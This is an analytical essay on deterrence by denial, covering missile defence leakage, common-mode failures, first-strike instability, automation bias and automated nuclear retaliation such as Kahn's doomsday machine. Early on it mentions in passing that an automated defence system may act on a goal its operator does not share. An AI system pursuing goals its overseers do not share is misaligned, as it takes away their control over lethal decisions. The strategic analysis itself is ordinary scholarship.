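# Automated Defence Systems and the Credibility of Deterrence by Denial

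## What deterrence by denial is and where automation enters it

Deterrence is the attempt to stop another party from doing something by persuading it that it would be worse off if it did. In military affairs it takes two main forms. Deterrence by denial means convincing a potential attacker that an attack would not achieve its aim. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate, whether or not the attack succeeds. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the distinction in a 1959 monograph, and strategists still use his terms.

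Deterrence by denial requires a defence, and much of that defence is now automated. Satellites and radars detect threats, computers calculate where a missile will land and which interceptor can reach it, and some systems can fire without a human order. An automated defence system is any system that detects, identifies or engages threats by machine, whether people approve its actions, supervise them or are not involved. Such a system may make a defence more credible because it reacts faster than a crew could. It may also fire at the wrong object, leave leaders less time to think, or act on a goal that its operator does not share.

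### Denial and punishment

Suppose a country fears that its neighbour will fire missiles at its main air base. It could deter the attack by denial, using interceptors, concrete aircraft shelters and standby repair crews to convince the neighbour that the base would be working again by morning and that there is no point in firing. Or it could leave the base exposed and deter by punishment, threatening to bomb the neighbour's ports in reply.

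Both methods work by influencing what the attacker believes. Snyder distinguished deterrence, which acts on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. A defence deters only while the attacker knows about it and thinks it is good, regardless of how good it actually is.

Snyder also warned that the line between denial and punishment is not perfectly sharp. An army that stops an invasion kills many invaders, and the prospect of those losses deters too. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* starts from this overlap and suggests classifying strategies by whether the threatened means are offensive and whether the defender would use them before or after the unwanted act. This classification is useful for automated systems because it separates an interceptor from a retaliatory missile even when the same radar serves both.

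### Capability, will and belief

Credibility is how far the other side believes that a defence will work or that the defender will carry out a threat. It has a capability part (will it work?) and a will part (will they act?). *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* adds that the defender has to communicate the threat and the adversary has to understand it. A simple model shows how the parts fit together. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, takes it from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

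p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender responds, C the cost of the attack to the attacker, R the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B the benefit it hopes for. Rearranged, the condition is that p must exceed B/(B + C + R). If the benefit is worth 10 and the cost and damage together come to 10, the attacker has to think a response more likely than not. If they come to 90, a one-in-ten chance of a response is enough.

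Following Snyder, Yamashita rates the damage threatened by punishment as high but the probability that the threat is carried out as generally low, because a government will hesitate to use hugely destructive weapons against an enemy who can answer in kind. Denial threatens less damage, but the probability of a response is high.

In the model, though, any response spoils the attack. Whether a defence would do so is uncertain, so under denial p has to be the probability that the defender fires and the shots work. If the defender is certain to fire but the defence holds six times in ten, p is 0.6, and more resolve won't raise it. Under punishment, a government with flawless nuclear missiles and a one-in-ten chance of using them has a p of 0.1, which better missiles won't improve. Denial therefore gains most from automation that improves accuracy or reaction time, and punishment from automation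 that takes the choice away from a hesitant leader.

Denial depends less on will than punishment does, partly because the fight comes to the defender. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) emphasizes that contact with an invading enemy triggers the response, which leaves little room for misreading. It contrasts this with a tripwire, a small force placed in harm's way to set off retaliation, with no hope of stopping the invasion. The other reason is the risk the defender would take by responding. Gallagher, in *State of Deterrence by Denial*, notes that adversaries may not believe an American threat of punishment if carrying it out would mean going nuclear, whereas denial meets the aggression in close to real time. An article in War on the Rocks observes that even non-nuclear punishment would mean striking Russian or Chinese soil.

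The argument is weaker for alliances and missile defence. A country under attack will usually shoot back, but a distant ally has to choose to join in. War on the Rocks' *Kill 'Em All?* argues that an American strategy built on rapidly destroying an invading force could increase doubts about whether Washington would intervene. In missile defence, the trigger is a sensor reading rather than a soldier crossing a border, and sensors can be wrong, which again leaves room for misreading.

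### Assurance, stability and containment

A threat deters only if holding back is safer than attacking. Assurance is the adversary's belief that it will not be struck if it holds back. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in treating assurance and a credible threat as the two halves of deterrence. She thinks autonomy may make a threat more credible, provided the owner can show the capability to the adversary, but may ruin assurance if no one can easily call the system off, or if the adversary suspects that no one can.

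Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed rival has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. It usually rests on second-strike capability, forces that can survive a first strike and still retaliate, such as submarines at sea. A surprise attack gains nothing if both sides have such forces, but leaders whose forces look vulnerable may feel that they must use them or lose them. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that AI-processed surveillance combined with precise conventional weapons could put even mobile missiles at some risk. A state whose missiles were at risk might turn to launch on warning, which means ordering retaliation on sensor evidence of an attack, before any weapon has landed.

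Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find risky forms of automation. If they are right, the governments keenest to automate will often be those with the least room for error.

Containment is the policy of keeping a rival from expanding by making each attempted advance fail. (In AI safety, the word can also mean confining an AI system.) The standard case is American policy towards the Soviet Union after 1945. Containment fits naturally with denial, repeated in many places over many years, but governments have also tried to contain rivals by threatening punishment. NATO relied on this threat in Europe because its conventional forces were much weaker than the Soviet ones. Yamashita describes how, once Soviet nuclear weapons could reach the American mainland, Europeans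 began to doubt that the United States had the will to retaliate on their behalf, even though it still had the capability.

### From detection to firing

Any air or missile defence has to complete the same steps: detect, identify, decide, assign a weapon, fire, and assess. When a ballistic missile is launched at a city, an infrared satellite detects its hot exhaust, and a ground radar picks it up once it has climbed above the horizon. Software joins the successive radar echoes into a track, compares the missile's speed, height and path with those of known missiles and aircraft, and projects a point of impact. The next step is to decide whether to engage, which depends on whether the object is hostile, whether it is heading for anything worth an interceptor, and whether it could be an airliner. If the decision is to engage, a computer chooses a launcher whose interceptor can reach the missile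 in time. When many missiles arrive at once, it also divides the available interceptors among them. Radar guides the interceptor towards its target, and in many designs the interceptor's own sensor guides the final approach. The radar then tracks whatever is left, so that the defence can determine whether a second shot is needed.

Computers have handled detection, tracking, weapon assignment and guidance for decades, and few people object, because no crew could do the arithmetic fast enough. Horowitz and colleagues find a similar pattern in nuclear operations, where parts of early warning, targeting and launch control are automated. These parts use mature technology, and a human often makes a decision before launch.

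The dispute is about identification and decision. Keeping a person at the decision step only partly settles it, because that person relies mostly on what the identification step has put on the screen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, means that the person responsible for catching a wrong label can accept it instead.

The sort of machine doing the identifying also matters. Most of the automation in service when Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 was rule-based. Engineers write if-then instructions for such a system, such as labelling a track a ballistic missile if it exceeds a certain speed and is descending towards a certain area. The system is reliable in the situations its engineers foresaw and often poor in others. In machine learning, engineers instead give a program many examples and let it find the patterns. This can cope with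 signals too messy for hand-written rules, but an enemy can craft inputs that cause confident mistakes or tamper with the training data, and the program can learn behaviour its designers did not intend. Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature at the time to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control.

Outsiders cannot inspect either kind, which makes deterrence harder still. Lonergan points out that AI systems are opaque and that militaries have reasons to keep them secret, so it is hard to show an adversary what they can do. Unlike a new tank division, a better classifier does not show up in satellite images.

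### How much time there is

The whole chain has to fit inside the flight of the missile, and ballistics sets the limit. Over short distances, a missile on the path that needs the least energy flies for about √(2d/g) seconds, where d is the distance in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For longer flights the curve of the Earth matters and the path is part of an ellipse. Leaving out air resistance and the time for which the motor burns, the equations give:

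| Missile | Example distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental | 10,000 km | about 32 minutes |
| Submarine-launched, fired from 2,000 km away | 2,000 km | about 12 minutes |
| Short-range | 300 km | about 4 minutes |

The first figure is close to the half-hour usually quoted for an intercontinental nuclear attack. The others vary considerably with distance, and an attacker can shorten them by firing on a flatter trajectory.

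Leaders have much less time than this to decide, because sensors must first detect the launch, crews must check that it is real, and someone has to reach the head of government. The order must then get to the forces before the first warhead does. A short-range missile leaves no time for a political decision, so the crew has to decide, possibly within seconds, from what its screen shows.

It is therefore not obvious whether automation helps. Horowitz and colleagues expect that, if used well, it could process warnings faster and give decision-makers more time. Trinkunas and Lin accept that better surveillance can relieve the pressure to decide quickly, but warn that several of the new technologies shorten the time frame of a crisis and make miscalculation more likely. These effects could both be real, since the time saved by one side's software is of little use if the other side has faster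 weapons.

### Who can stop it, and what it fires at

Short flight times reduce the role people play in automated defence. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part once the system is on. If the operator freezes, a system with a human on the loop goes ahead and fires, whereas one that needs approval does not. One system can combine these arrangements, with software tracking targets unsupervised while an officer approves every launch. In some designs, switching between arrangements may need only a change of setting, which an adversary would struggle to detect.

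How much automation matters depends on what the system is for, and public debate tends to conflate three functions: warning, interception and retaliation. Automated warning systems alert a person. Automated interception systems fire at something already in flight, and Golden Dome, the American plan for a national missile shield, is mainly an interception project. Automated retaliation systems attack another country. One example is the Soviet Perimeter system, which was reportedly meant to guarantee a nuclear response if a first strike had killed the leadership. Interception supports deterrence by denial, retaliation supports deterrence by punishment, and warning supports both.

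Mistakes in warning, interception and retaliation differ just as much. A false warning does no damage if somebody doubts it in time. A mistaken interception can waste a missile or bring down an airliner, and a mistaken retaliation starts a war. The functions are also connected, because one satellite alert can set off both an interception and a discussion of whether to strike back. A government that trusts its interceptors can respond to a doubtful alert of a few missiles by firing interceptors and waiting to see what lands, while one that relies on launch on warning has to decide whether to retaliate before it knows if the attack is real.

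## Theory: how good a defence must be to deter, and when it invites a first strike

### The attacker's choice

A government weighing an attack compares what it might win with what the attempt will cost. Let V be the value of the prize, C the cost of trying, and d the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the defence holds. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − d, so attacking makes sense when

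(1 − d)V > C

The defence deters if d exceeds 1 − C/V. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prize is worth 100 and the attempt costs 30. The attacker then has to believe that the defence will hold more than seven times in ten. If the prize is worth 300, the threshold rises to 0.90. If the prize stays at 100 but the cost doubles to 60, a d of just over 0.40 is enough. (The attacker pays C whether or not the attack works, unlike the costs in George's model, which arise only if the defender responds.)

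How good a defence must be therefore depends on who is attacking and why. A mediocre defence can deter an expensive raid for a small gain, and a very good one can fail to deter a government that wants the prize badly enough. The inequality also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by holding back. A leader who expects to lose 20 by waiting, perhaps because he thinks his own forces are about to be attacked, will go ahead unless d exceeds 0.90. Credible assurance that they will not be attacked reduces the loss he expects from waiting, and so lowers the d needed to deter him.

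### How much gets through

Leakage is the share of attacking weapons that get through a defence. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an enemy fires 100 missiles, the defender fires two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has an independent 0.8 chance of a hit. Both interceptors miss a given missile with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so four missiles get through on average.

Firing both interceptors at once takes 200 interceptors. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a post on a specialist website, contrasts this with "shoot-look-shoot", in which the defender fires once, checks the result, and fires again only at the missiles still coming. This leaves the same four leakers but uses about 120 interceptors, 100 in the first round and 20 in the second. It works only if the defender has time for a second shot and sensors that can tell a hit from a miss, so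 fast automated assessment could save a lot of money.

If four missiles get through, whether the defence has succeeded depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker that needs 20 hits to close an air base has almost no chance of getting them, so d is close to 1. If the missiles are nuclear and one hit on a city is enough, the defence has to stop all 100. The chance of that is 0.96 to the power of 100, or less than 2%. Interceptors that are excellent at deterring a conventional attack can therefore be a negligible obstacle to a nuclear one.

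*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) applied this reasoning to a Pentagon requirement. The Pentagon wanted 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an attack, with four interceptors fired at each target. Wilkening calculated that, against 20 warheads, even a system that met this requirement would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping them all. This is just short of the 0.70 in the first example.

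### Faults that every interceptor shares

All of this assumes that one interceptor's miss tells us nothing about the next one's. A common-mode failure, one fault that disables many parts of a defence at once, breaks the assumption. Add a 5% chance of a fault that lets all 100 missiles through, and the average number of leakers becomes 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.8. Extra interceptors do little about it:

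| Shots at each missile | Average leakers, all shots independent | Average leakers with a 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 5.2 |

The average number of missiles that get through never falls below five, however many interceptors the defender buys. This average is a little misleading, because no single attack would produce it. With two shots at each missile, about four get through in most attacks, but in one attack in twenty they all do.

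Wilkening writes the chance of destroying a warhead as

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

where k is the chance that a single shot works and n is the number of shots. P(track) is the chance that the system detects and tracks the warhead, classifies it correctly and passes the data to the interceptors. More shots improve only the part in brackets, so K can never exceed P(track).

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from intercontinental missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, one of its interceptors reportedly failed a test because of its battery. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme for the Pentagon, then said it would fix every interceptor, so they apparently all shared the weakness. Earlier, less demanding tests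 had not revealed it.

Shared software makes independence even more doubtful. Identical copies of a program will make the same mistake when they receive the same data, whereas two batteries from the same factory differ slightly, so one may work where the other fails. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a technical assessment by a panel of physicists and engineers, explains that a GMD interceptor chooses its target by comparing what its infrared sensor detects with stored information about how the warhead should look. If that information is wrong, four more interceptors will probably pick the wrong object too. A machine-learning classifier adds another shared source of error, its training data.

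An attacker has a strong reason to look for such a fault, because fooling the shared software could save all its missiles, while defeating one interceptor saves only one. In the air base example, with a prize of 100 and a cost of 30, an unknown fault with a 5% chance of appearing leaves d at about 0.95, and the attacker is deterred. If the attacker's engineers become 40% confident that they can trigger the fault at will, the attacker's estimate of d falls to about 0.60 and the attack becomes worthwhile. The defence hasn't changed, and the defender may not know that it has stopped deterring.

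However, the attacker cannot test the trick on the real system without revealing it, and a routine software update might close the hole just before the war. The defender can also add a second layer with different sensors and different code. If each layer has a 5% chance of a shared fault, and faults in the two layers are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 400. Layers that rely on the same radar or command network lose much of this benefit.

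### What technical assessments have found

The American Physical Society panel studied whether the United States could stop an attack much smaller than 100 missiles, either one intercontinental missile from North Korea or ten in quick succession. It concluded that US capabilities are low and will probably remain low for 15 years. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency disagreed with an earlier edition of the study.

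GMD interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 scripted tests since 1999. If shots at that rate were independent, firing four would destroy a warhead about 96% of the time. American Physical Society panellists note, however, that in every successful test the planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys in the tests were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference.

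A real attacker would make its decoys look like warheads. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. Suppose, using Wilkening's model, that 10 warheads arrive with 90 decoys, and that the software correctly labels 95% of the warheads but mistakes half the decoys for warheads. The defender then has about 55 objects to shoot at, and it ignores one warhead in twenty. If it sets the software to label more objects as warheads, it will miss fewer warheads but shoot at more decoys. The panel expects the United States to fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object, so its 44 interceptors are enough for about ten objects.

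The tests matter to deterrence as well as to engineering. The Missile Defense Agency presents them as a message to other countries that missiles are a poor investment. The panel points out that this gives the agency a reason to keep the tests easy, because a failure would be visible to those countries. An adversary can read the published criticism, so a string of easy successes may not raise its estimate of d by much.

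The panel's figures for interceptors in orbit put a price on human judgement. Such an interceptor has to reach a missile while its engine is still burning, which is about 289 seconds for North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and about 170 for the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. Each interceptor also spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, so the defender needs a great many of them:

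| Attack | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Hwasong-15s | about 4,000 | about 5,500 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | about 16,000 | about 36,000 |

Giving a person half a minute to check whether a launch is real more than doubles the fleet needed against the faster-burning missile. A government paying for the system would therefore be under strong pressure to let the software fire by itself, and would have a technical argument for doing so.

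### How a shield can make a first strike look possible

So far the side with the defence has been the side that fears attack, but the analysis changes if it also has the weapons to strike first.

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the late 1950s that a country's deterrent depends on the weapons that would survive an enemy attack and could still reach their targets. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), a version of his argument published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, opens with his opponents' view that a modest stockpile is enough, because if 500 hydrogen bombs can devastate the Soviet Union, it hardly matters whether the Soviets can deliver 5,000. Wohlstetter replied that a retaliatory force has to survive the first strike, receive its orders and get past the enemy's defences, and that having warheads in peacetime does not guarantee it can do any of this.

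A shield that is almost useless against a full attack can be very effective against one weakened by a first strike. Suppose one country has 100 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of a hit, and its rival has 300 warheads. If the rival fires them all, the interceptors stop about 80 and about 220 land, which is still enough to ruin the country. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 270 of the warheads, it can fire three interceptors at each of the remaining 30. The average number that land is then 30 × 0.2³ = 0.24, and the chance that none lands is nearly four in five.

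Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, puts the point briefly: the better the missile defence, the less thorough the first strike has to be. The weaker side can work this out for itself, and it has several ways to respond:

| What the weaker side does | Warheads that face the shield | Average number that land |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 0.24 |
| Doubles its arsenal, with one in ten still surviving | 60 | 5.6 |
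| Disperses its missiles so that one in five survives | 60 | 5.6 |
| Launches all of them on warning | 300 | 220 |

Building more warheads and dispersing forces both help the weaker side a lot, but they take years and cost money. Launching on warning needs no new warheads and restores the whole deterrent at once if the warning is real. It is the weaker side's cheapest remedy, but also the one most likely to start a war by mistake, because the warning may be false.

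All of this can happen even if the stronger side is not planning an attack. It may find the odds in the example unattractive, because if its shield has a 5% chance of a common-mode failure, there is a 5% chance that all 30 surviving warheads will hit it, and few leaders would risk that unless survival was at stake. But the weaker side cannot safely assume that the interceptors will fail. The American Physical Society panel says that planners who have to look 20 years ahead tend to assume the worst, and it counts fear of missile defences among the reasons each superpower ended up with more than 10,000 strategic warheads in the Cold War.

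The first step in the example, destroying 270 of 300 warheads, is also very hard. The attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers and hit hardened silos, all before the other side could launch. Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues conclude in the RAND study *Disrupting Deterrence* that a single technology is rarely decisive when deterrence fails. They see the greatest danger where several technologies work together, and identify interacting forms of automation as a serious risk to stability. A shield fits this pattern because it is threatening mainly when its owner can also track and destroy the other side's missiles before launch.

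### The argument for building defences anyway

Supporters of missile defence begin with attacks that nobody can deter. A missile launched by accident or by a rogue officer does not reflect a government's decision, so no threat of retaliation would have prevented it, but an interceptor may still save the city it was heading for. Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) sought criteria for balancing the two aims in its title, because weapons that are good at preventing a war may be bad at limiting the damage if one comes. Small attacks are also the easiest to stop. A defender with 100 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of stopping a missile, could fire four at each of two stray missiles and would stop both more than 99% of the time, assuming no decoys and no faults shared between interceptors.

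The usual objection is that nobody knows how likely an unintended launch is. In *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Wilkening wonders whether a defence against asteroids should come first, since scientists can estimate the odds of an impact. The objection is fair when deciding how much to spend, but weaker as an argument against having any missile defence. People insure against many things whose probability they cannot calculate, and the false alarms of the Cold War suggest that the risk of an unintended launch was never zero.

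A missile defence may deter more by creating doubt in the attacker's mind than by protecting its targets. Lawrence Korb and Stephen Cimbala, writing in The National Interest's *The Future of Missile Defense* (2024), argue that even the present American defences complicate any attacker's plans. A planner who would otherwise know roughly what each missile will do has to allow for interceptors performing well, send more missiles at each target and accept a larger war. A defence that would fail in practice can therefore still deter a cautious opponent. Korb and Cimbala also warn that complex systems tend to fail partially and unpredictably, and that the damage may not be obvious until it has spread. The defender may therefore discover how good its shield is only after relying on it.

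A shield can also make its owner bolder. The American political scientist Robert Powell analysed nuclear crises as contests in which each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. Suppose a leader will accept a 2% risk of nuclear attack to win a particular dispute. If a shield halves the damage the leader expects from an attack, the same reasoning justifies a 4% risk. Taking that risk gives the leader more bargaining power, but the expected damage is unchanged and the chance of nuclear war has doubled. The opponent might foresee this and give way sooner, as supporters of defences hope. Whether it would depends on how much it cares about the dispute, which interceptors don't change.

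Perhaps the best argument for a limited shield is that it gives leaders more time. A president who trusts the interceptors can wait to decide on retaliation until a doubtful alert proves true or false. This benefit disappears in a large attack, and it also depends on the type of defence. GMD targets warheads in mid-flight, a phase that lasts 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves some time to think. An orbital system could leave no time to decide whether to intercept, though retaliation would still be a separate decision.

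The physicist Freeman Dyson made the most ambitious version of the case in the 1980s. As Korb and Cimbala describe it, Dyson wanted the United States and Russia to cut their nuclear arsenals step by step while improving their defences, since a shield works better against fewer warheads. But once each side is down to 30 warheads and has 100 interceptors, neither can count on retaliating, and both depend entirely on their own shields. If one side then found a software fault shared across the other's interceptors, it would have a usable nuclear advantage that it would not have had if each side still had 300 warheads.

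### What it costs to stay ahead

Attackers can saturate a defence by sending more objects than it can engage. Whether this is worthwhile in the long run depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. The American Physical Society panel estimates that North Korea could add a missile to an attack for about $20 million, while the United States would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much on orbital interceptors to counter it. The estimate uses older launch prices, and the panel accepts that cheap commercial rockets could cut the US cost by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold cut would still leave the United States spending about 100 times as much as North Korea.

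Pimpale thinks that AI could reverse the ratio by the mid-2030s for a country with a large enough lead. On this view, aerospace costs consist mostly of intellectual work such as design, testing and paperwork, and AI could do this work cheaply enough to reduce the cost of military hardware tenfold. But Pimpale's example starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, so a tenfold cut in the interceptor's cost would only make the two equal. Reversing the ratio requires a $100,000 interceptor, which is a hundredfold cut. At the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production, where Pimpale also expects some savings. However,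 a rival could start building more missiles without being sure that the forecast is right.

The arms race can therefore begin long before the shield works. The American Physical Society panel observes that a defence against nuclear missiles protects decisively only when it is almost perfect, but affects other countries' plans immediately. Advocates reply that American policy was deliberately modest. In *Defending America*, Trachtenberg (2025), who favours a stronger shield, complains that successive administrations confined it to small attacks from countries such as North Korea and declined to build one against Russia or China. Forty-four interceptors cannot stop the Russian arsenal. In 2016, however, Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat that the programme should counter, and Golden Dome's larger ambitions have since made it harder to believe that the shield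 is meant only for small attacks.

*National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Glaser and Fetter, 2001) argues that if a shield concerned only a few small states, the question would be the normal one of whether it worked and was worth the money. But a shield also affects Russia and China. Of the limited options, Glaser and Fetter found the best case for interceptors based on land or at sea that strike a missile while its engine is burning, before it can release most decoys. Such a system is also more reassuring to Russia and China, because an interceptor stationed close to North Korea may be unable to reach missiles rising from deep inside either country. In Brookings' *Limited National and Allied Missile Defense*, James Lindsay and Michael O'Hanlon, who had written a book in favour of a limited shield, praised the rigour of Glaser and Fetter's analysis.

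Of the options, this compromise worried the major powers least, but North Korea's switch to solid fuel has since weakened it the most. The American Physical Society panel calculates that even fast interceptors carried by drones off the Korean coast could not catch a Hwasong-18 launched from a variety of sites before it had gained enough speed to reach the United States. Putting interceptors in orbit would help with the timing, but satellites that pass over North Korea also pass over China.

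### Confidence in retaliation and risky automation

A country that doubts its ability to retaliate can also give machines a larger part in the retaliation. Horowitz (2026) theorises in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A state with submarines safely at sea gains little from an automatic trigger and would take on all the risk of its going wrong, while a state that fears losing its retaliatory forces in the first ten minutes of an attack might accept that risk.

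Horowitz had made a similar argument with Scharre and Velez-Green in 2019. The newer paper adds an account of how trust in a technology changes. At first, people expect more of the machine than it can do and rely on it too much, and automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. Disappointment follows, and they may then trust the machine too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. A government that is both insecure and in the early, enthusiastic stage would be the most worrying case, because it would want the automation badly and overrate it. It would also have to train any machine-learning warning system on simulated data, since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks.

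The theory fits some of what governments have done. American officials, who have good reason to trust their submarines, have shown little enthusiasm for AI at the core of nuclear operations. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting. Russia is harder to explain, because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and has still pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's sense of inferiority in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear ones. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in a second strike does not fully explain how willing a state is to automate. He also suggests that autocrats may favour machines because they distrust their own officers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their behaviour cannot separate this explanation from the first. Horowitz says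 that the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim.

Horowitz mainly discusses drones and sensors that could track a state's mobile launchers and submarines, which might shake its confidence that it could retaliate. He doubts that they will work as well as some people fear, because launchers move while the attacker is passing on their position, and because small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably. A missile shield could also shake that confidence, by threatening the warheads that survive a first strike. If Horowitz is right, one country's automated defence may lead its rival to automate retaliation. The rival's system would be the more dangerous of the two, because mistaken retaliation would start a war.

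Horowitz proposes that nuclear powers agree to keep a person in control of any decision to launch. He acknowledges that the governments most tempted by an automatic trigger, those least sure of their second strike, would also be the least willing to sign.

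## Theory: giving up human choice to make a threat believable

A government whose missiles would survive an attack may still want automatic retaliation because it fears that nobody believes it would fire them. Automation is one radical solution, because it takes the decision away from the person who would otherwise have to make it.

### Why a ruinous threat is hard to believe

In 1954 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes how critics saw that the policy could force a president to choose between suicide and surrender. If Soviet troops seized part of an allied country, he could launch a war that would destroy the United States too, or he could let the territory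 go. Moscow could guess that he would let it go, because the threat would already have failed and carrying it out would not bring the territory back.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will forfeit if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Scholars of international relations use "tying hands" for anything that makes backing down impossible or very damaging. An alliance treaty is supposed to do this by staking a country's reputation. A computer that launches missiles without human approval would make backing down impossible.

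### Leaving something to chance

Saying that one *might* retaliate does not help much. In *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) points out that a government that says it may act admits that it may not, and that it still has the choice. The threat is stronger if the outcome is partly outside the government's control, so that it can say "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure". Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. If two people are in a rowing boat and one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. If he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over even if neither of them wants it to.

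A small chance of war can be enough to deter. Suppose the target gains 1 if it defies the threat and avoids war, but loses X if war follows. On average, it loses by defying once the chance of war exceeds 1/(1 + X). If the loss is 99 times the gain, any chance above 1% is enough. Keeping the chance small also protects the threatener if he misjudges the target. If he threatens a one-in-twenty risk of war and the target defies him anyway, he still has a 95% chance of avoiding war.

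Schelling's purest example is a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if the wrong number comes up, the box sets off total war. Its owner tells the Russians the odds and shows them that the box will run until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it. The box is dangerous from the moment it starts, so the daily odds of war must be low enough to give the Russians time to comply. A deterrent that acts only if somebody crosses a line does not have this limit. Making its response certain may be more than the threat needs, but in theory it does no harm.

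### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the research institute RAND, imagined an extreme case in which retaliation is certain. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine reprint of a passage from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes a $10 billion device whose only function is to destroy all human life. It lies thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets it off.

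Apart from the risk of coding errors, Kahn thought the machine looked like the ideal deterrent to a direct attack. A paper from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does well on the first four. Kahn rejected it because it was not controllable enough. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people too automatically. He also objected to a version triggered by humans, because it would give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He expected most decision-makers to prefer a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodation to the point of surrender, to having such a machine.

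He also considered a version for lesser offences, in which the United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would then rush to build a machine and publish a code of their own, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. Committing first helps only if the other side has not already made a conflicting commitment.

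An aggressor can also gain this advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, imagine Russia invading Estonia and announcing that an automated system will launch nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. NATO, rather than Russia, would then have to decide whether to trigger the system.

### Threat and assurance in one condition

Schelling noticed that a threat can go off even though the target complies. A dog that bites trespassers may bite some people who are not trespassing, and a robber's gun may fire before the victim has handed over the money. For the target, this weakens the reason to comply. Let qv be the chance of retaliation after the target crosses the line, and qc the chance that it gets hit even though it respected the line. Let L be its loss from a strike and G its gain from crossing. Crossing is worth G − qvL on average, and holding back is worth −qcL.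 The target therefore holds back if

(qv − qc)L > G

The first term is the threat and the second is the failure of assurance. With L = 100 and G = 20, and with probabilities invented for illustration:

| Who controls retaliation | qv | qc | (qv − qc)L | Does the target hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human leader | 0.30 | 0.01 | 29 | Yes |
| A reliable automatic system | 0.90 | 0.02 | 88 | Yes |
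| An automatic system that often misfires | 0.90 | 0.75 | 15 | No |

The reliable machine deters far more strongly than the leader, even though it doubles the chance of a strike by mistake. The leader is already enough to deter an attack for a gain of 20, but if the gain is 50, for example, only the machine does.

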